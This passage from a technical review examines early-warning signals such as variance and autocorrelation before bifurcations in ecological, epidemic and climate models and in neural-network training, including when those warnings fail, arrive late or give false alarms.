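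Dylewsky, Anand and Bauch (2024) built a classifier of this kind in *Early Warning Signals for Bifurcations Embedded in High Dimensions*. They generated each training example from a random system of three equations with terms up to fifth order. They fixed the lower-order terms so that the system had a fold, Hopf, pitchfork or transcritical bifurcation and chose the rest at random. They then added noise and moved the control parameter steadily through the bifurcation. They kept only the record from before the transition, observed it along a random direction, cut it to between 30 and 600 steps and rescaled it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A quarter of the examples had no bifurcation. From a single series, the network returns a probability for each of the four types and for "no bifurcation".

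This training gives the network access to more than λ. The parameter changes during each record, so the network can use how the equilibrium drifts and how the fluctuations grow, which differ between a fold and a transcritical bifurcation. Dylewsky and colleagues left the drift in the data, while many other methods remove it first. Such preprocessing choices can affect the result, as Dablander and Bury (2022) argue in their letter *Deep learning for tipping points*.

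Their main test was a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which begins to shed vortices at a Hopf bifurcation. The network processed the flow at each point in space separately. The probability it assigned to a Hopf bifurcation stayed low through most of the steady regime and rose as the shedding approached. It also predicted Hopf bifurcations at many scattered points in a turbulent flow that was not approaching any transition. Smoothing the output over regions about as wide as the cylinder, or half as wide as the turbulent channel, removed these false alarms and raised the AUC from 0.84 to 1. The AUC measures how well the method separated a flow that was about to change from one that was not, rather than how often the network identified the right type of bifurcation.

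The classifier's type labels look doubtful on real data. Every July the rain belt over West Africa jumps northwards, and the network's alarm rose in the weeks before, most strongly off the coast, where an earlier study had found the atmosphere becoming unstable. The network gave the fold by far the highest probability, but the mechanism proposed in that earlier study is not a fold or any other type in the training set. Dylewsky and colleagues consider an unknown fold possible but purely speculative, and treat the output only as an alarm. The network has to divide its probability among five fixed answers, so a system that fits none of them still receives one of the labels. Such networks also tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1 even when they are much less accurate than those probabilities imply.

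Even a correct label would not always show whether a jump is coming, because the classifier has only one class for the Hopf and one for the pitchfork, and each has a gradual and an abrupt form. Dylewsky and colleagues call distinguishing abrupt from gradual changes an open problem on which such classifiers have shown promise, but say that their own results do not improve on existing techniques. In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) apply a network trained on simple theoretical models to catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions, and report that it reliably predicted observed changes in climate and in ecological populations. However, few observed transitions have an independently established type, as the experiments in the previous section showed, so it is hard to check whether a network identifies the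 type correctly.

### Estimating the cubic term

Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, estimate the missing nonlinear term itself. They fit

du/dt = μu + su³

to the record, where u is the displacement from equilibrium, μ plays the part of λ, and s is the cubic coefficient. The method takes the change between successive measurements, divides it by the time between them and finds the μ and s that best reproduce the result by least squares. A negative s means that the sides of the valley steepen away from the floor, as they do before a supercritical pitchfork. A positive s means that they flatten towards a ridge on each side, as they do before a subcritical one.

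They tested the method on simulations of the pitchfork with noise, rescaled so that the noise strength is 1 and s is exactly −1 or +1. If the original cubic coefficient is 1, the scaled distance |μ| is the ordinary distance d divided by σ, so at σ = 0.01 a scaled distance of 10 means d = 0.1. They used 50 distances between 100 and 0.1 and twelve record lengths between 1 and 5,000 scaled time units, and simulated 100 runs of each type at every setting. The AUC here is the probability that a random subcritical run yields a larger estimate of s than a random supercritical one.

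With the longest records, the AUC was about 0.6 at a distance of 100 from the bifurcation and close to 1 at a distance of about 10. With records of 100 to 500 units, it also came close to 1, but only near the bifurcation. The AUC was lower with records of 10 to 50 units, and with still shorter ones it stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range.

With the shortest records, 1 unit long, the AUC fell to about 0.42 for distances below about 1, slightly worse than guessing. The estimates of s were strongly negative for both types, probably because the largest excursion in a short record is just the point where the system turned back, which makes the sides of the valley look steeper than they are. With 100 runs of each type, 0.42 is only about two standard errors below 0.5, too small a difference to justify reversing the prediction.

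The records have to be so long because the cubic pull is weak. By a rough calculation, the typical displacement at a distance of 10 is about 0.22, where the cubic pull is only half a per cent of the linear one. For nearly Gaussian fluctuations over a long record of length T, the standard error of the estimated s is about √(4|μ|³/(3T)), so the record needed grows with the cube of the distance. The table shows the record length that reduces this error to 0.5, which puts the two possible values of s four standard errors apart. The last column gives the average time before noise carries a subcritical system to one of its ridges, using the approximation that Sanders and colleagues fitted to their exact results.

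| Scaled distance | Record needed | Record needed, in recovery times | Average time to reach a ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |
| 6 | 1,150 | 6,900 | 15 million |
| 5 | 670 | 3,300 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 340 | 1,400 | 990 |
| 3 | 140 | 430 | 40 |

At a distance of 3, the subcritical system typically reaches a ridge long before the record is complete. Sanders and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the large fluctuations that carry information about the sides of the valley can also push the system out of it before the bifurcation. Stronger noise or a larger cubic term makes the type easier to identify but also makes an early escape more likely. In their simulations, the longest records stopped being usable at a distance of about 3.5 because too few subcritical runs survived to the end.

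The third column of the table shows which systems the method is practical for. A distance of 5 requires a record about 3,300 recovery times long. That takes 11 minutes for a laboratory device that recovers in a fifth of a second, but an ecosystem that recovers in a month would need nearly 280 years of data, with the control parameter almost constant throughout.

The simulations also give a favourable picture in two ways. First, Sanders and colleagues kept a setting if at least 10 per cent of the subcritical runs survived for the whole record, and they computed the AUC from the survivors only. At the edge of the usable range, up to nine in ten subcritical systems would have escaped before anyone could classify them. Second, the AUC depends only on how the estimates rank, but an observer with one record has to choose a threshold for s, and the best one may not be zero.

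Measuring a system at many points in space shortens the record needed. Sanders and colleagues repeated the test on the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a standard model of how patterns such as convection rolls form, and recorded the whole field at each moment. They reached high AUC values with records of 20 units or less. The improvement was greatest when fluctuations of many wavelengths contributed, since each adds information. But a large fluctuation at any one place can start an escape, and at some of the short record lengths the subcritical runs became unusable farther from the bifurcation than in the non-spatial model.

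In all these tests, the fitted equation had the same form as the one that produced the data, and its equilibrium was known. Sanders and colleagues leave real measurements and other bifurcations to future work. A system without the symmetry of a pitchfork normally also has a quadratic term, which an observer would have to include in the fit. That term is the same for a fold and a transcritical bifurcation, as the equations at the start of this section show, so a longer record at one parameter value would not help distinguish them.

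### What the state itself shows

If the average state has a natural zero, it can distinguish a fold from a transcritical transition where the fluctuations cannot. In the pasture with proportional grazing, the biomass is 10(1 − c) and the recovery rate is 1 − c, so the recovery rate is a tenth of the biomass and both reach zero together. In the pasture with saturating grazing, the recovery rate is 0.78 at a biomass of 8.89 and 0.47 at a biomass of 7.32. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at a biomass of 4.9, close to the 4.78 at which the pasture collapses.

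An ecologist could therefore plot the recovery rate against the average population. A line that reaches zero recovery at zero population suggests a transcritical bifurcation, and a line that reaches zero recovery at a population well above zero suggests a fold. This method doesn't require measuring the control parameter, but it requires good estimates of the recovery rate. With 200 measurements one time unit apart at each of the two grazing rates, the data from the collapsing pasture would differ from a line through the origin by only about 1.2 standard errors. With 5,000 measurements at each rate, the difference would be about six standard errors.

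A population's decline towards zero is weaker evidence when the fold lies at a low population. The proportionally grazed pasture with constant removal, for example, collapses from a biomass of 1, a tenth of what the land could support. In a noisy record, the decline towards that point would look much like a gradual extinction.

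## When is the warning absent, late or false?

Variance and autocorrelation can stay flat or fall before a real transition, or rise when none is coming, if the assumptions behind using them as warning signals do not hold. Each of these failures affects some of the four bifurcation types more than others.

### Noise that fades with the population

Suppose a population is heading for a transcritical extinction, with d the growth rate it has left:

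dx/dt = d·x − x².

The stable population is x = d, and the slope there is −d. If the noise has strength g at that population, the variance is g²/(2d), so whether the variance rises or falls as the population shrinks depends on how g changes. Weather that adds or removes a fixed number of animals gives g = σ. Random births and deaths give g = σ√x, because their effects partly cancel in a large population. Weather that changes the growth rate affects every animal alike and gives g = σx.

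| Distance d | Variance, g = σ | Variance, g = σ√x | Variance, g = σx | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | σ²/(2d) | σ²/2 | σ²d/2 | e^(−d) |
| 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 2σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.125σ² | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 12.5σ² | 0.5σ² | 0.02σ² | 0.96 |

The population slows down and its autocorrelation rises equally in all three cases. An ecologist who watched only the variance would see it rise as a warning with additive noise, stay constant with g = σ√x, and fall with g = σx, which would wrongly suggest that the population was safe. If the form of the noise is known, transforming x restores the signal. The variance of ln x is σ²/(2d) when g = σx, and the variance of √x is σ²/(8d) when g = σ√x.

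O'Regan and Burton (2018), in *How Stochasticity Influences Leading Indicators of Critical Transitions*, derived formulas for these indicators near transcritical, fold and pitchfork bifurcations. Autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation rose in every combination of bifurcation and noise, but the variance could rise, fall or settle at a constant. The fold was the most robust, because random variation in its control parameter acts as additive noise and the variance still rises. In their examples of falling variance before a fold, the noise vanishes exactly at the fold. This assumption is hard to justify for a harvested population that collapses at half its carrying capacity, where many births and deaths still occur.

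A modeller can easily get the direction of the change in variance wrong. Suppose people can catch a disease repeatedly in a population of 10,000, and R₀, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, falls from 2 towards the transcritical point at 1. If the model treats every infection and every recovery as a separate random event, the variance in the number of infected people rises from 5,000 at R₀ = 2 to about 9,500 at 1.05. If it combines them into net growth and a loss from crowding, the variance falls from 5,000 to about 480. Both versions have the same average behaviour, but the first is more realistic because infections and recoveries continue near the threshold even when they almost cancel. When the transmission rate itself fluctuates, the variance rises until R₀ reaches 4/3 and then falls, and an observer could mistake that fall for a sign that the danger has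 passed.

Noise can also weaken for reasons unrelated to the state. In *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024) simulated an approach to a fold while reducing the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06. The variance misleadingly fell while the autocorrelation rose. The same conflict appeared in a plankton model, where random changes in the prey were proportional to the prey population, which declined towards the fold.

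The proposed remedy estimates, for each state the system visits, the average and the variability of its movement in the next instant. The slope of the average movement at the equilibrium gives the recovery rate and the variability gives the noise strength, so changes in the two can be told apart. In simulations, this method detected the loss of stability in both cases, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 closely spaced measurements per window. It also assumes that successive random disturbances are independent. If they become more persistent, even autocorrelation can give a false warning, because it rises even when the system's recovery has not changed.

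### Jumps before the threshold

Before a fold, a ridge separates the system from the distant state, and noise can carry it over the ridge early. In the fold's normal form the ridge stands (4/3)d^(3/2) above the valley floor. Kramers' formula, the standard result for escape under weak noise, gives the average waiting time as

(π/√d)·e^(8d^(3/2)/(3σ²)).

For a fold with noise σ = 0.1, the mean time before noise causes a jump is about 160 billion time units at a distance d = 0.2 from the bifurcation, 46,000 at d = 0.1 and 280 at d = 0.05. A small move towards the bifurcation can therefore take the system from practically safe to likely to jump soon.

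A slower drift gives the noise more time to trigger a jump at each distance from the fold, so the jump comes farther from it. Adding up the risk along the way gives a median jump at about d = 0.044 if the parameter drifts by 0.0001 per time unit, and at 0.089 if it drifts a hundred times more slowly. By then the variance has risen 4.8-fold from its value at d = 1 in the faster case and 3.4-fold in the slower one. Slow drift helps the fluctuations settle, as the theory requires, but here it also means the jump comes before the variance rises most steeply.

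Noise can also cause an early jump near the subcritical pitchfork and Hopf, because the region from which the system returns shrinks to nothing as the bifurcation approaches. At a transcritical extinction, chance fluctuations can take the population to zero before d reaches its critical value. In the normal forms of the supercritical pitchfork and Hopf, noise cannot cause an early jump because there is no distant state to fall into.

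In *On the effect of forcing on fold bifurcations and early-warning signals*, Remo, Fuhrmann and Jäger model a population that needs a minimum density to grow and collapses at a fold as an outside stress increases. They add a random stress that varies within fixed limits, and prove that the average recovery rate then stays away from zero right up to the collapse. This is because the population must survive the worst spell the random stress can produce, and a long enough spell eventually occurs. In their simulations, a random stress of between 0 and 6 units brought the collapse forward by the full 6 units, although the population still recovered quickly between bad spells.

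Some warning remains, because recovery rates measured over short intervals vary more as the collapse approaches, and the slowest reach zero. Whether an observer sees slowing therefore depends on the measurement interval and the length of the record. If a second parameter changes along with the stress, the average recovery rate can keep moving away from zero until the collapse.

### Conditions that change too quickly

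Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, compared how the speed of change affects the warning before a fold and before a transcritical bifurcation. They simulated harvested populations with a carrying capacity of 100 and noise proportional to the population, with 100 runs at each of 11 speeds, including zero. They measured the trend in five indicators with Kendall's τ, stopping ten steps before the collapse.

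In full records, slower forcing gave stronger trends at both bifurcations, because a slowly harvested population yields more data. Cutting every record to its last 240 or so points reversed the result. A fast-forced population covers much of the approach to the bifurcation in 240 steps, while a slowly forced one starts the window close to collapse and changes little within it. A manager with a fixed number of years of monitoring has a similarly limited record, so a weak trend may just mean that the change is slow.

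In the models, the speed of approach seems to matter more before a fold than before a transcritical bifurcation. The exception was the standard deviation before the transcritical, whose trend barely depended on speed. The form of the noise may explain this, because when the noise term g is proportional to the population, the variance should fall towards a transcritical extinction at any speed.

Whether a change counts as fast depends on how quickly the system recovers from disturbances. *No warning for slow transitions* raises this problem for oceans and ice sheets, which respond slowly, because human activity is changing the climate much faster than it changed before the ancient transitions in which researchers found slowing. Evidence from those transitions may therefore overstate the warning available now.

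Even a real warning signal can give the wrong date for the transition. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, study a method that assumes a fold approached at constant speed, where λ² falls linearly and can be extrapolated to zero to find the threshold. For the transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf, the real part of λ changes linearly instead. Extrapolating λ² from its current slope before a transcritical therefore gives half the true remaining time. Extrapolating λ before a fold gives twice the true time, which is the more dangerous mistake because the transition comes sooner than predicted.

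Ashwin and colleagues show that the extension can fail in three other ways, even at a fold. The forcing may not keep rising, the system may still be too far from the fold for the normal form to apply, or the eigenvalue that dominates now may not be the one that will reach zero. They also simulate a slow system driving a faster one. When the slow system tips, it can push the fast one past its own fold within the same event. The fast system's warning then lasts about as long as the slow system takes to tip, even if the original forcing took far longer.

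### Departure after the threshold

At the transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf, a system can stay near the old equilibrium well after it has become unstable. Let r rise steadily from −a at speed ε, so that r = −a + εt. Close to the old equilibrium, dx/dt = rx, and the solution is

x(t) = x(0)·e^(−at + εt²/2).

The exponent returns to zero at t = 2a/ε, when r = +a. The displacement shrinks until r = 0, then grows, and regains its starting size only when r is as far above zero as it began below. With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the displacement falls to about 4 millionths of its starting size at r = 0 and returns to its starting size at r = 0.5. The amplitude near a Hopf bifurcation obeys the same equation.

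Without noise, the delay in r does not depend on ε, so even an extremely slow sweep would have the same delay. Additive noise keeps the displacement from becoming as small, which shortens the delay. At a value r past the threshold, the typical displacement is about σ(π/ε)^(1/4)·e^(r²/(2ε)), whatever the starting point. The table shows the r at which it reaches 0.1 for σ = 0.0001, next to the corresponding delay for a fold.

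| Speed ε | Transcritical, pitchfork, Hopf; no noise, from r = −1 | The same types, σ = 0.0001 | Fold, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | r = 1 | r = 0.099 | r = 0.023 |
| 0.00001 | r = 1 | r = 0.0087 | r = 0.0011 |

The fold's delay follows from dx/dt = r + x² with r = εt, whose solution goes to infinity at r = 2.34ε^(2/3). This delay is short and does not depend on where the sweep began, because no equilibrium remains to hold the system. At the safe bifurcations, the gap between upward and downward sweeps shrinks as the sweep slows because of noise.

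Noise proportional to x has the opposite effect, because it vanishes at the old equilibrium and cannot push the system away from it. For g = σx, the median path returns to its starting size at r = a + σ², slightly later than without noise. This may partly explain why studies disagree on whether noise lengthens or shortens the delay.

If the indicators rise before r = 0 but the visible change is delayed for a long time, a manager may dismiss the alarm although the equilibrium has already lost its stability. Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, examined this for a disease that emerges at a transcritical bifurcation, where R₀ rises through 1. They simulated 300 records for each of three kinds of noise and used a statistical test to find when the number of infected people jumped. Variance predicted the jump better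 than autocorrelation did under strong noise, and counts of infected people who reported to a doctor were more reliable than counts of social-media posts.

Two choices limit what their comparison can show. They count a rise in the indicators before R₀ = 1 as a false positive if the jump comes later, although slowing is supposed to warn of that threshold. Their transmission rate also reaches the threshold in 14.5 days, while an infection in the model takes about 26 days to clear once a patient has reported it, so the fluctuations do not have time to respond.

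### Alarms without a bifurcation

Slowing before a smooth response, with no threshold at all, was the false alarm that Kéfi and colleagues found in their pasture. A system with several variables can imitate slowing even when no eigenvalue changes. Suppose y drives x:

dx/dt = −x + ky, dy/dt = −2y,

with independent noise of strength σ on each. The eigenvalues are −1 and −2 whatever the value of k. The variance of x, however, is σ²(1/2 + k²/12), which rises from 0.5σ² at k = 0 to 8.8σ² at k = 10. For measurements 0.1 time units apart, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.986. The one-variable formula would turn that into a recovery time of 7 instead of 1. Each kick to y passes to x in amplified form, so a disturbance grows before it dies out.

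A system is non-normal when its eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that strongly non-normal systems produce the standard warning signals far from any bifurcation, and that these signals are clearest when the non-normality grows while the eigenvalues stay fixed. The paper also reports non-normal dynamics in electrical recordings of the brain during epileptic seizures, and argues that many systems thought to be near a tipping point need re-examination.

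They point out that almost every matrix is non-normal, but a slight departure from normality has a slight effect, and a constant one raises the indicators without producing a trend. A false trend needs strong non-normality that increases during the record, and nobody has shown how common that is. Someone who measures both variables can also detect a false trend by fitting a matrix to the two records, as Hobden and colleagues do, because the eigenvalues would not have changed.

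False warnings can also come from the usual test of whether Kendall's τ is large enough to count as evidence of a trend. In *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2026) simulated systems near each type of equilibrium with the control parameter held fixed, so any trend arose by chance. When the window was half as long as the record, a common choice, a test that should find a false trend 5 per cent of the time found one more than 50 per cent of the time.

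The sliding window causes these false warnings. In a record of 100 points with a window of 50, each window shares 49 points with the next, so one unusual stretch moves many successive values of the indicator in the same direction. Values of τ near zero become rare, and strong rises and falls become common. Versions of the test that correct for autocorrelation did better but still failed, as did windows that overlapped less. The bifurcation type made hardly any difference, because with a fixed parameter every type behaves like the same linear process.

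False trends include falls as well as rises. The linear process looks the same when run backwards, so half of the false trends should be falls, which leaves a false rise in more than a quarter of stable systems. If one monitored system in twenty were approaching a bifurcation, and the test detected every one, more than four in five alarms would still be false. Gamot and colleagues recommend simulating many records from a stationary model fitted to the data and counting how often they give a τ as large as the observed one. This replaces the faulty assumption about the distribution of τ, but the result then depends on the model.

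*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* noted in 2012 that proposed methods hardly ever came with an expected error rate. In Clements and Ozgul's simulations with no forcing, τ scattered around zero, much more widely in records cut to 240 points than in longer ones.

### Transitions outside the theory

Everything so far concerns an equilibrium in a smooth valley. To see why the smoothness matters, replace x² in the fold's normal form with |x|:

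dx/dt = r + |x|.

When r is negative, the system has a stable equilibrium at x = −d and an unstable one at x = +d. They meet at r = 0 and vanish, as at a fold, but the slope at the stable equilibrium stays at −1 until they meet. Variance and autocorrelation therefore stay flat until the equilibrium is close enough to the kink for fluctuations to reach it.

Hastings and Wysham (2010) argue that many ecological systems will not show the typical indicators, because nonlinear dynamics combined with a variable environment lead to models without smooth valleys. They support the argument with simulations of several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions.

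A chaotic population can collapse without its recovery slowing first, because it never settles at a resting point to which it could recover. A simple model is xₙ₊₁ = Rxₙ(1 − xₙ), where x is the population in one generation as a fraction of the level that would wipe out the next. The largest value x can reach is R/4, so the population can reach the lethal level once R rises to 4. At R = 4.01 the population lasts about 30 generations on average and then collapses. At R = 4 the variance is 1/8 and successive values are uncorrelated, whereas slowing recovery would make the variance diverge and bring the autocorrelation near 1.

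These transitions are global, because the range over which the system moves collides with something far from any equilibrium. As when paths rearrange in gradient systems, no eigenvalue at an equilibrium goes to zero.

Defenders of early-warning signals can reply that the theory does not predict a signal here, because these examples lie outside its assumptions. In later work with Boettiger and Ross, Hastings himself framed the question as which classes of system should show a signal. This is little help to someone monitoring an unfamiliar lake, who does not know which class it belongs to. For that observer, flat indicators are weak evidence of safety unless there is independent reason to expect a slow approach to a local bifurcation.

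## Where could a bifurcation sit in the training of a neural network?

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, and training lowers it step by step. In gradient descent, the standard method, each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

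new w = w − α∇L(w).

Here w is the list of weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight, and the learning rate α sets the length of the step. When the steps are very small, the weights follow gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w). This is the same motion as the ball in honey, but on a landscape with one direction for every weight.

The loss often stays nearly flat for many steps and then drops sharply. The drop reflects a bifurcation only if a control parameter has drifted past a critical value. If the weights are the state, the control parameter could be the learning rate, the mix of data or anything else that changes during training. In a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, the activity could be the state and the slowly changing weights the control parameter. The loss may also drop without a bifurcation, because the weights can take a long time to leave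 a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts in some directions and repels in others.

### Leaving a saddle

Consider a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, and which should learn to multiply by s. Its loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

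τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2014 that a two-layer linear network starting from small weights learns each pattern in its data along an S-shaped curve.

The curve is S-shaped. With s = 1, a network that starts at u = 0.001 gets halfway after about 3.5τ, and one that starts at u = 0.000001 gets halfway after about 6.9τ. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2.2τ in both cases. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens the plateau but doesn't change how long the jump takes.

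The point a = b = 0 is the saddle. Weights with the same sign grow away from it, and equal weights with opposite signs shrink towards it. Since s stays fixed, the saddle stays equally unstable throughout the plateau, and recovery does not slow before the plateau ends. A small difference between a and b dies out at the rate (s − u)/τ, and this rate is still 99 per cent of its initial value when u reaches 0.01.

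The precursor here is u itself. In the run that starts at 0.000001, u grows ten-thousandfold in the first 4.6τ while the loss falls by only 2 per cent. Someone who knew which product to watch could forecast the jump from its steady exponential growth, but finding that product is hard in a network with millions of weights. The variance in a sliding window would probably rise too, simply because u is growing, so the better test for a bifurcation is to disturb the weights at several times and see whether they recover more slowly.

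### The weights as the state

The equation for u is the transcritical normal form with s in the place of r, apart from constant factors. Nothing bifurcates in the example because s does not change, but a small addition lets the same network cross a threshold during training. Trainers often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. With a penalty of (c/2)(a² + b²), equal weights obey

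τ da/dt = (s − c)a − a³,

which is the supercritical pitchfork with r = s − c. When c is larger than s, the weights stay at zero and recover from disturbances at the rate (c − s)/τ. If the trainers slowly lower c, or if the data change so that s rises, recovery slows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and the weights then grow as √(s − c). A network that starts with c already below s leaves a saddle and gives no such warning. The loss curve could look much the same in both cases.

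Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, studies thresholds of this kind in a larger network. Each of its m hidden units applies the function (1 − β)z + β tanh z to a weighted sum z of d inputs, so the network is linear at β = 0 and fully nonlinear at β = 1. In the linear network with ten units and five inputs, 45 of the 50 independent directions in which the input weights can move leave the output unchanged, so the loss is flat along them. Regularisation of strength c gives the loss a curvature of c along these directions. Raising β then lowers the smallest curvature until it reaches zero at about β = c/κ, where κ is the rate at which it first falls.

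For the ten-unit network, κ is 0.0056, and Alexander's direct computation gives a crossing at β = 0.72. The formula gives 0.71 if c is 0.004, the value that the paper's other figures for this network imply.

The type of bifurcation depends on the shape of the function. Near zero, tanh has almost no quadratic term, so the reduced equation for the critical direction has a quadratic coefficient of only −0.0028, compared with a cubic coefficient of 0.622. Alexander calls this a near-pitchfork, but strictly it is a transcritical bifurcation with a fold close to it. By these coefficients, the fold lies about 0.0008 before the crossing in β, and the jump there changes the weights by little more than 0.01. The transcritical form should be easy to see for functions with a substantial quadratic term at zero, such as softplus.

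The cubic coefficient is uncertain because Alexander's calculation leaves out how the network's other weights adjust as it moves along the critical direction. This adjustment always lowers the coefficient. If the effect were large enough, the bifurcation would be subcritical and the jump would no longer be tiny. Alexander also assumes that the original minimum persists through the crossing, and notes that without this assumption the generic event is a fold.

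Width also matters, because the threshold in β grows roughly in proportion to cm. In Alexander's computations, networks with up to 15 units reach the threshold, while those with 20 or more never do. Another passage in the paper reports a much flatter line that would keep the threshold within reach up to a width of 100. That is incompatible with the first result, which agrees with the formula. At a fixed regularisation strength, then, a wide network of this kind has no such bifurcation.

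Ordinary training doesn't vary β, so the result describes how the landscape changes along an artificial path. But the threshold also depends on c, which trainers can change during a run. To a first approximation, lowering c through about 0.0056 in the fully nonlinear ten-unit network would cross the same threshold. The recovery rate along the critical direction would fall in proportion to the distance from the threshold, as it does before any transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. At the threshold itself, perturbations of a symmetric system decay as 1/√t instead of exponentially. Alexander offers this as a mechanism for plateaus in training, but only for the reduced gradient flow, not for training with random batches of data.

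### Why plain gradient flow has no Hopf point

Near an equilibrium, the table of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, governs gradient flow. The entry for weights i and j equals the entry for j and i, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. For two weights, the Hessian therefore has the form

( p  q )
( q  m )

and its eigenvalues are (p + m)/2 ± √((p − m)²/4 + q²). The expression under the root is never negative, so both eigenvalues are real. In the Hopf normal form, the two off-diagonal entries are −ω and ω, which puts −ω² in the place of q² and makes the eigenvalues complex. The same holds for any number of weights, because a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. However complicated the loss, gradient flow cannot pass through a Hopf bifurcation.

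Two networks trained against each other can cycle instead of settling. Suppose one network adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. Then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so the point (x, y) circles the origin forever, and no single loss can keep falling along its path.

Most training methods use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and can make the weights oscillate. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) analyses the case in which 90 per cent of the momentum carries over. The eigenvalues are complex over almost the whole stable range, so the weights do oscillate, but these oscillations always shrink by about 5 per cent per step. The instability therefore cannot arise through a Hopf-type bifurcation and occurs in another way.

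### Finite steps and the flip

Real training takes steps of finite length, which makes possible a bifurcation that gradient flow does not have. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature k, the slope at displacement x from the minimum is kx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − αk. If αk is between 1 and 2, the weights overshoot the minimum and land closer to it on the other side. At αk = 2 they land as far away as they started, and above 2 they land farther away each time. The change at αk = 2 is the flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation, which also appeared in the Ricker model of a harvested population.

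Gradient descent first loses stability along the direction of largest curvature, when that curvature, called the sharpness, reaches 2/α, where α is the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that training on the whole dataset at once tends to raise the sharpness to this threshold. Training then continues there, at what they called the edge of stability, with the weights oscillating along the sharpest direction while the loss keeps falling on average. The sharpness therefore acts as a control parameter that drifts during training, even when the learning rate is fixed.

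The behavior beyond the threshold depends on the higher-order terms. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, uses the first Lyapunov coefficient, which for a single weight is positive if 3(L‴)² > L″L⁗, where primes mark derivatives of the loss at the minimum. A positive coefficient makes the flip supercritical, so a small, stable alternation between two points replaces the minimum. In the two-weight network with s = 1, the minimum at a = b = 1 loses stability at α = 1. Both weights alternate between 0.95 and 1.05 at α = 1.01, and between 0.81 and 1.12 at α = 1.1. The size of the alternation grows as the square root of the distance past the threshold, like the new state at a supercritical pitchfork.

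The minima of that network form a valley, the curve ab = 1, along which the sharpness is a² + b². The sharpness is 4.25 at a = 2 and b = ½, and 2 at a = b = 1. Gan shows that alternating across such a valley also pushes the weights along it towards lower sharpness, which can bring the sharpness back below the threshold. Gan also proves that, under some conditions on the landscape, gradient descent with a learning rate exactly at the threshold converges if it starts close enough. The theory does not explain why the sharpness rises, or why real networks should have a positive coefficient, although the evidence so far suggests that they do.

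Without higher-order terms to counteract it, the growth continues. Itin fitted a linear model with 7,850 weights to 2,000 images, a problem with constant curvature, and gradient descent with momentum diverged in all 39 runs above the threshold.

The flip has warning signs of its own. Let R be the sharpness as a fraction of its threshold value. Itin gives the variance of the displacement along the sharpest direction, under random gradient noise of variance σ², as

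variance = ασ²/(2k(1 − R)),

which grows as one over the distance, as before a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. The same recurrence gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 2R, with or without momentum. The table shows what happens as the sharpness rises at a fixed learning rate.

| R | Variance relative to R = 0.5 | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Disturbance lost per step, no momentum | Disturbance lost per step, momentum 0.9 |
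|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 25 | −0.98 | 2% | 5% |

The autocorrelation falls, so an observer who expected it to rise would misread the approach to the bifurcation. With momentum, recovery does not slow until R reaches 0.9993, yet the variance grows 25-fold. The eigenvalues keep the same size while their eigenvectors become nearly parallel. This non-normal amplification can also cause false alarms, but here the alarm would be correct.

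### A delayed flip in a trained network

A drifting parameter can also delay the departure from the old equilibrium at a flip. Itin measured this delay in a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 2,000 small pictures of clothing. After 1,500 steps of ordinary training at R = 0.5, Itin adjusted the learning rate at every step so that R rose steadily from a chosen starting value. A second copy of the network started with its weights displaced by one millionth along the sharpest direction and took steps of the same length. The gap between the two copies shows when the network actually leaves the minimum.

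The gap first shrank, in some runs by eight orders of magnitude, and then grew back. With R rising by 0.003 per step, a sweep that began at R = 0.1 reached the threshold at R = 1 after 300 steps, and the gap returned to its initial size about 38 steps later, at R = 1.115. In a sweep that began at 0.9, it did so at 1.020. The theory for very slow sweeps predicts that this happens at 1.118 and 1.029. These delays are much shorter than the distance R covered below the threshold, unlike in the normal forms, because the gap grows far faster above the threshold than it shrinks below it.

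In all 81 sweeps, a two-variable linear model with no fitted coefficients predicted the exact step at which the gap returned to its initial size. Three runs were excluded, and the model's errors were larger in the slowest sweeps. As expected, noise shortened the memory of the starting point. With very weak noise, the exit still depended on where the sweep began. With noise a hundred times stronger, every sweep that began at or below R = 0.5 exited at R = 1.05 to 1.06. After another hundredfold increase in noise, the gap grew as soon as R passed 1.

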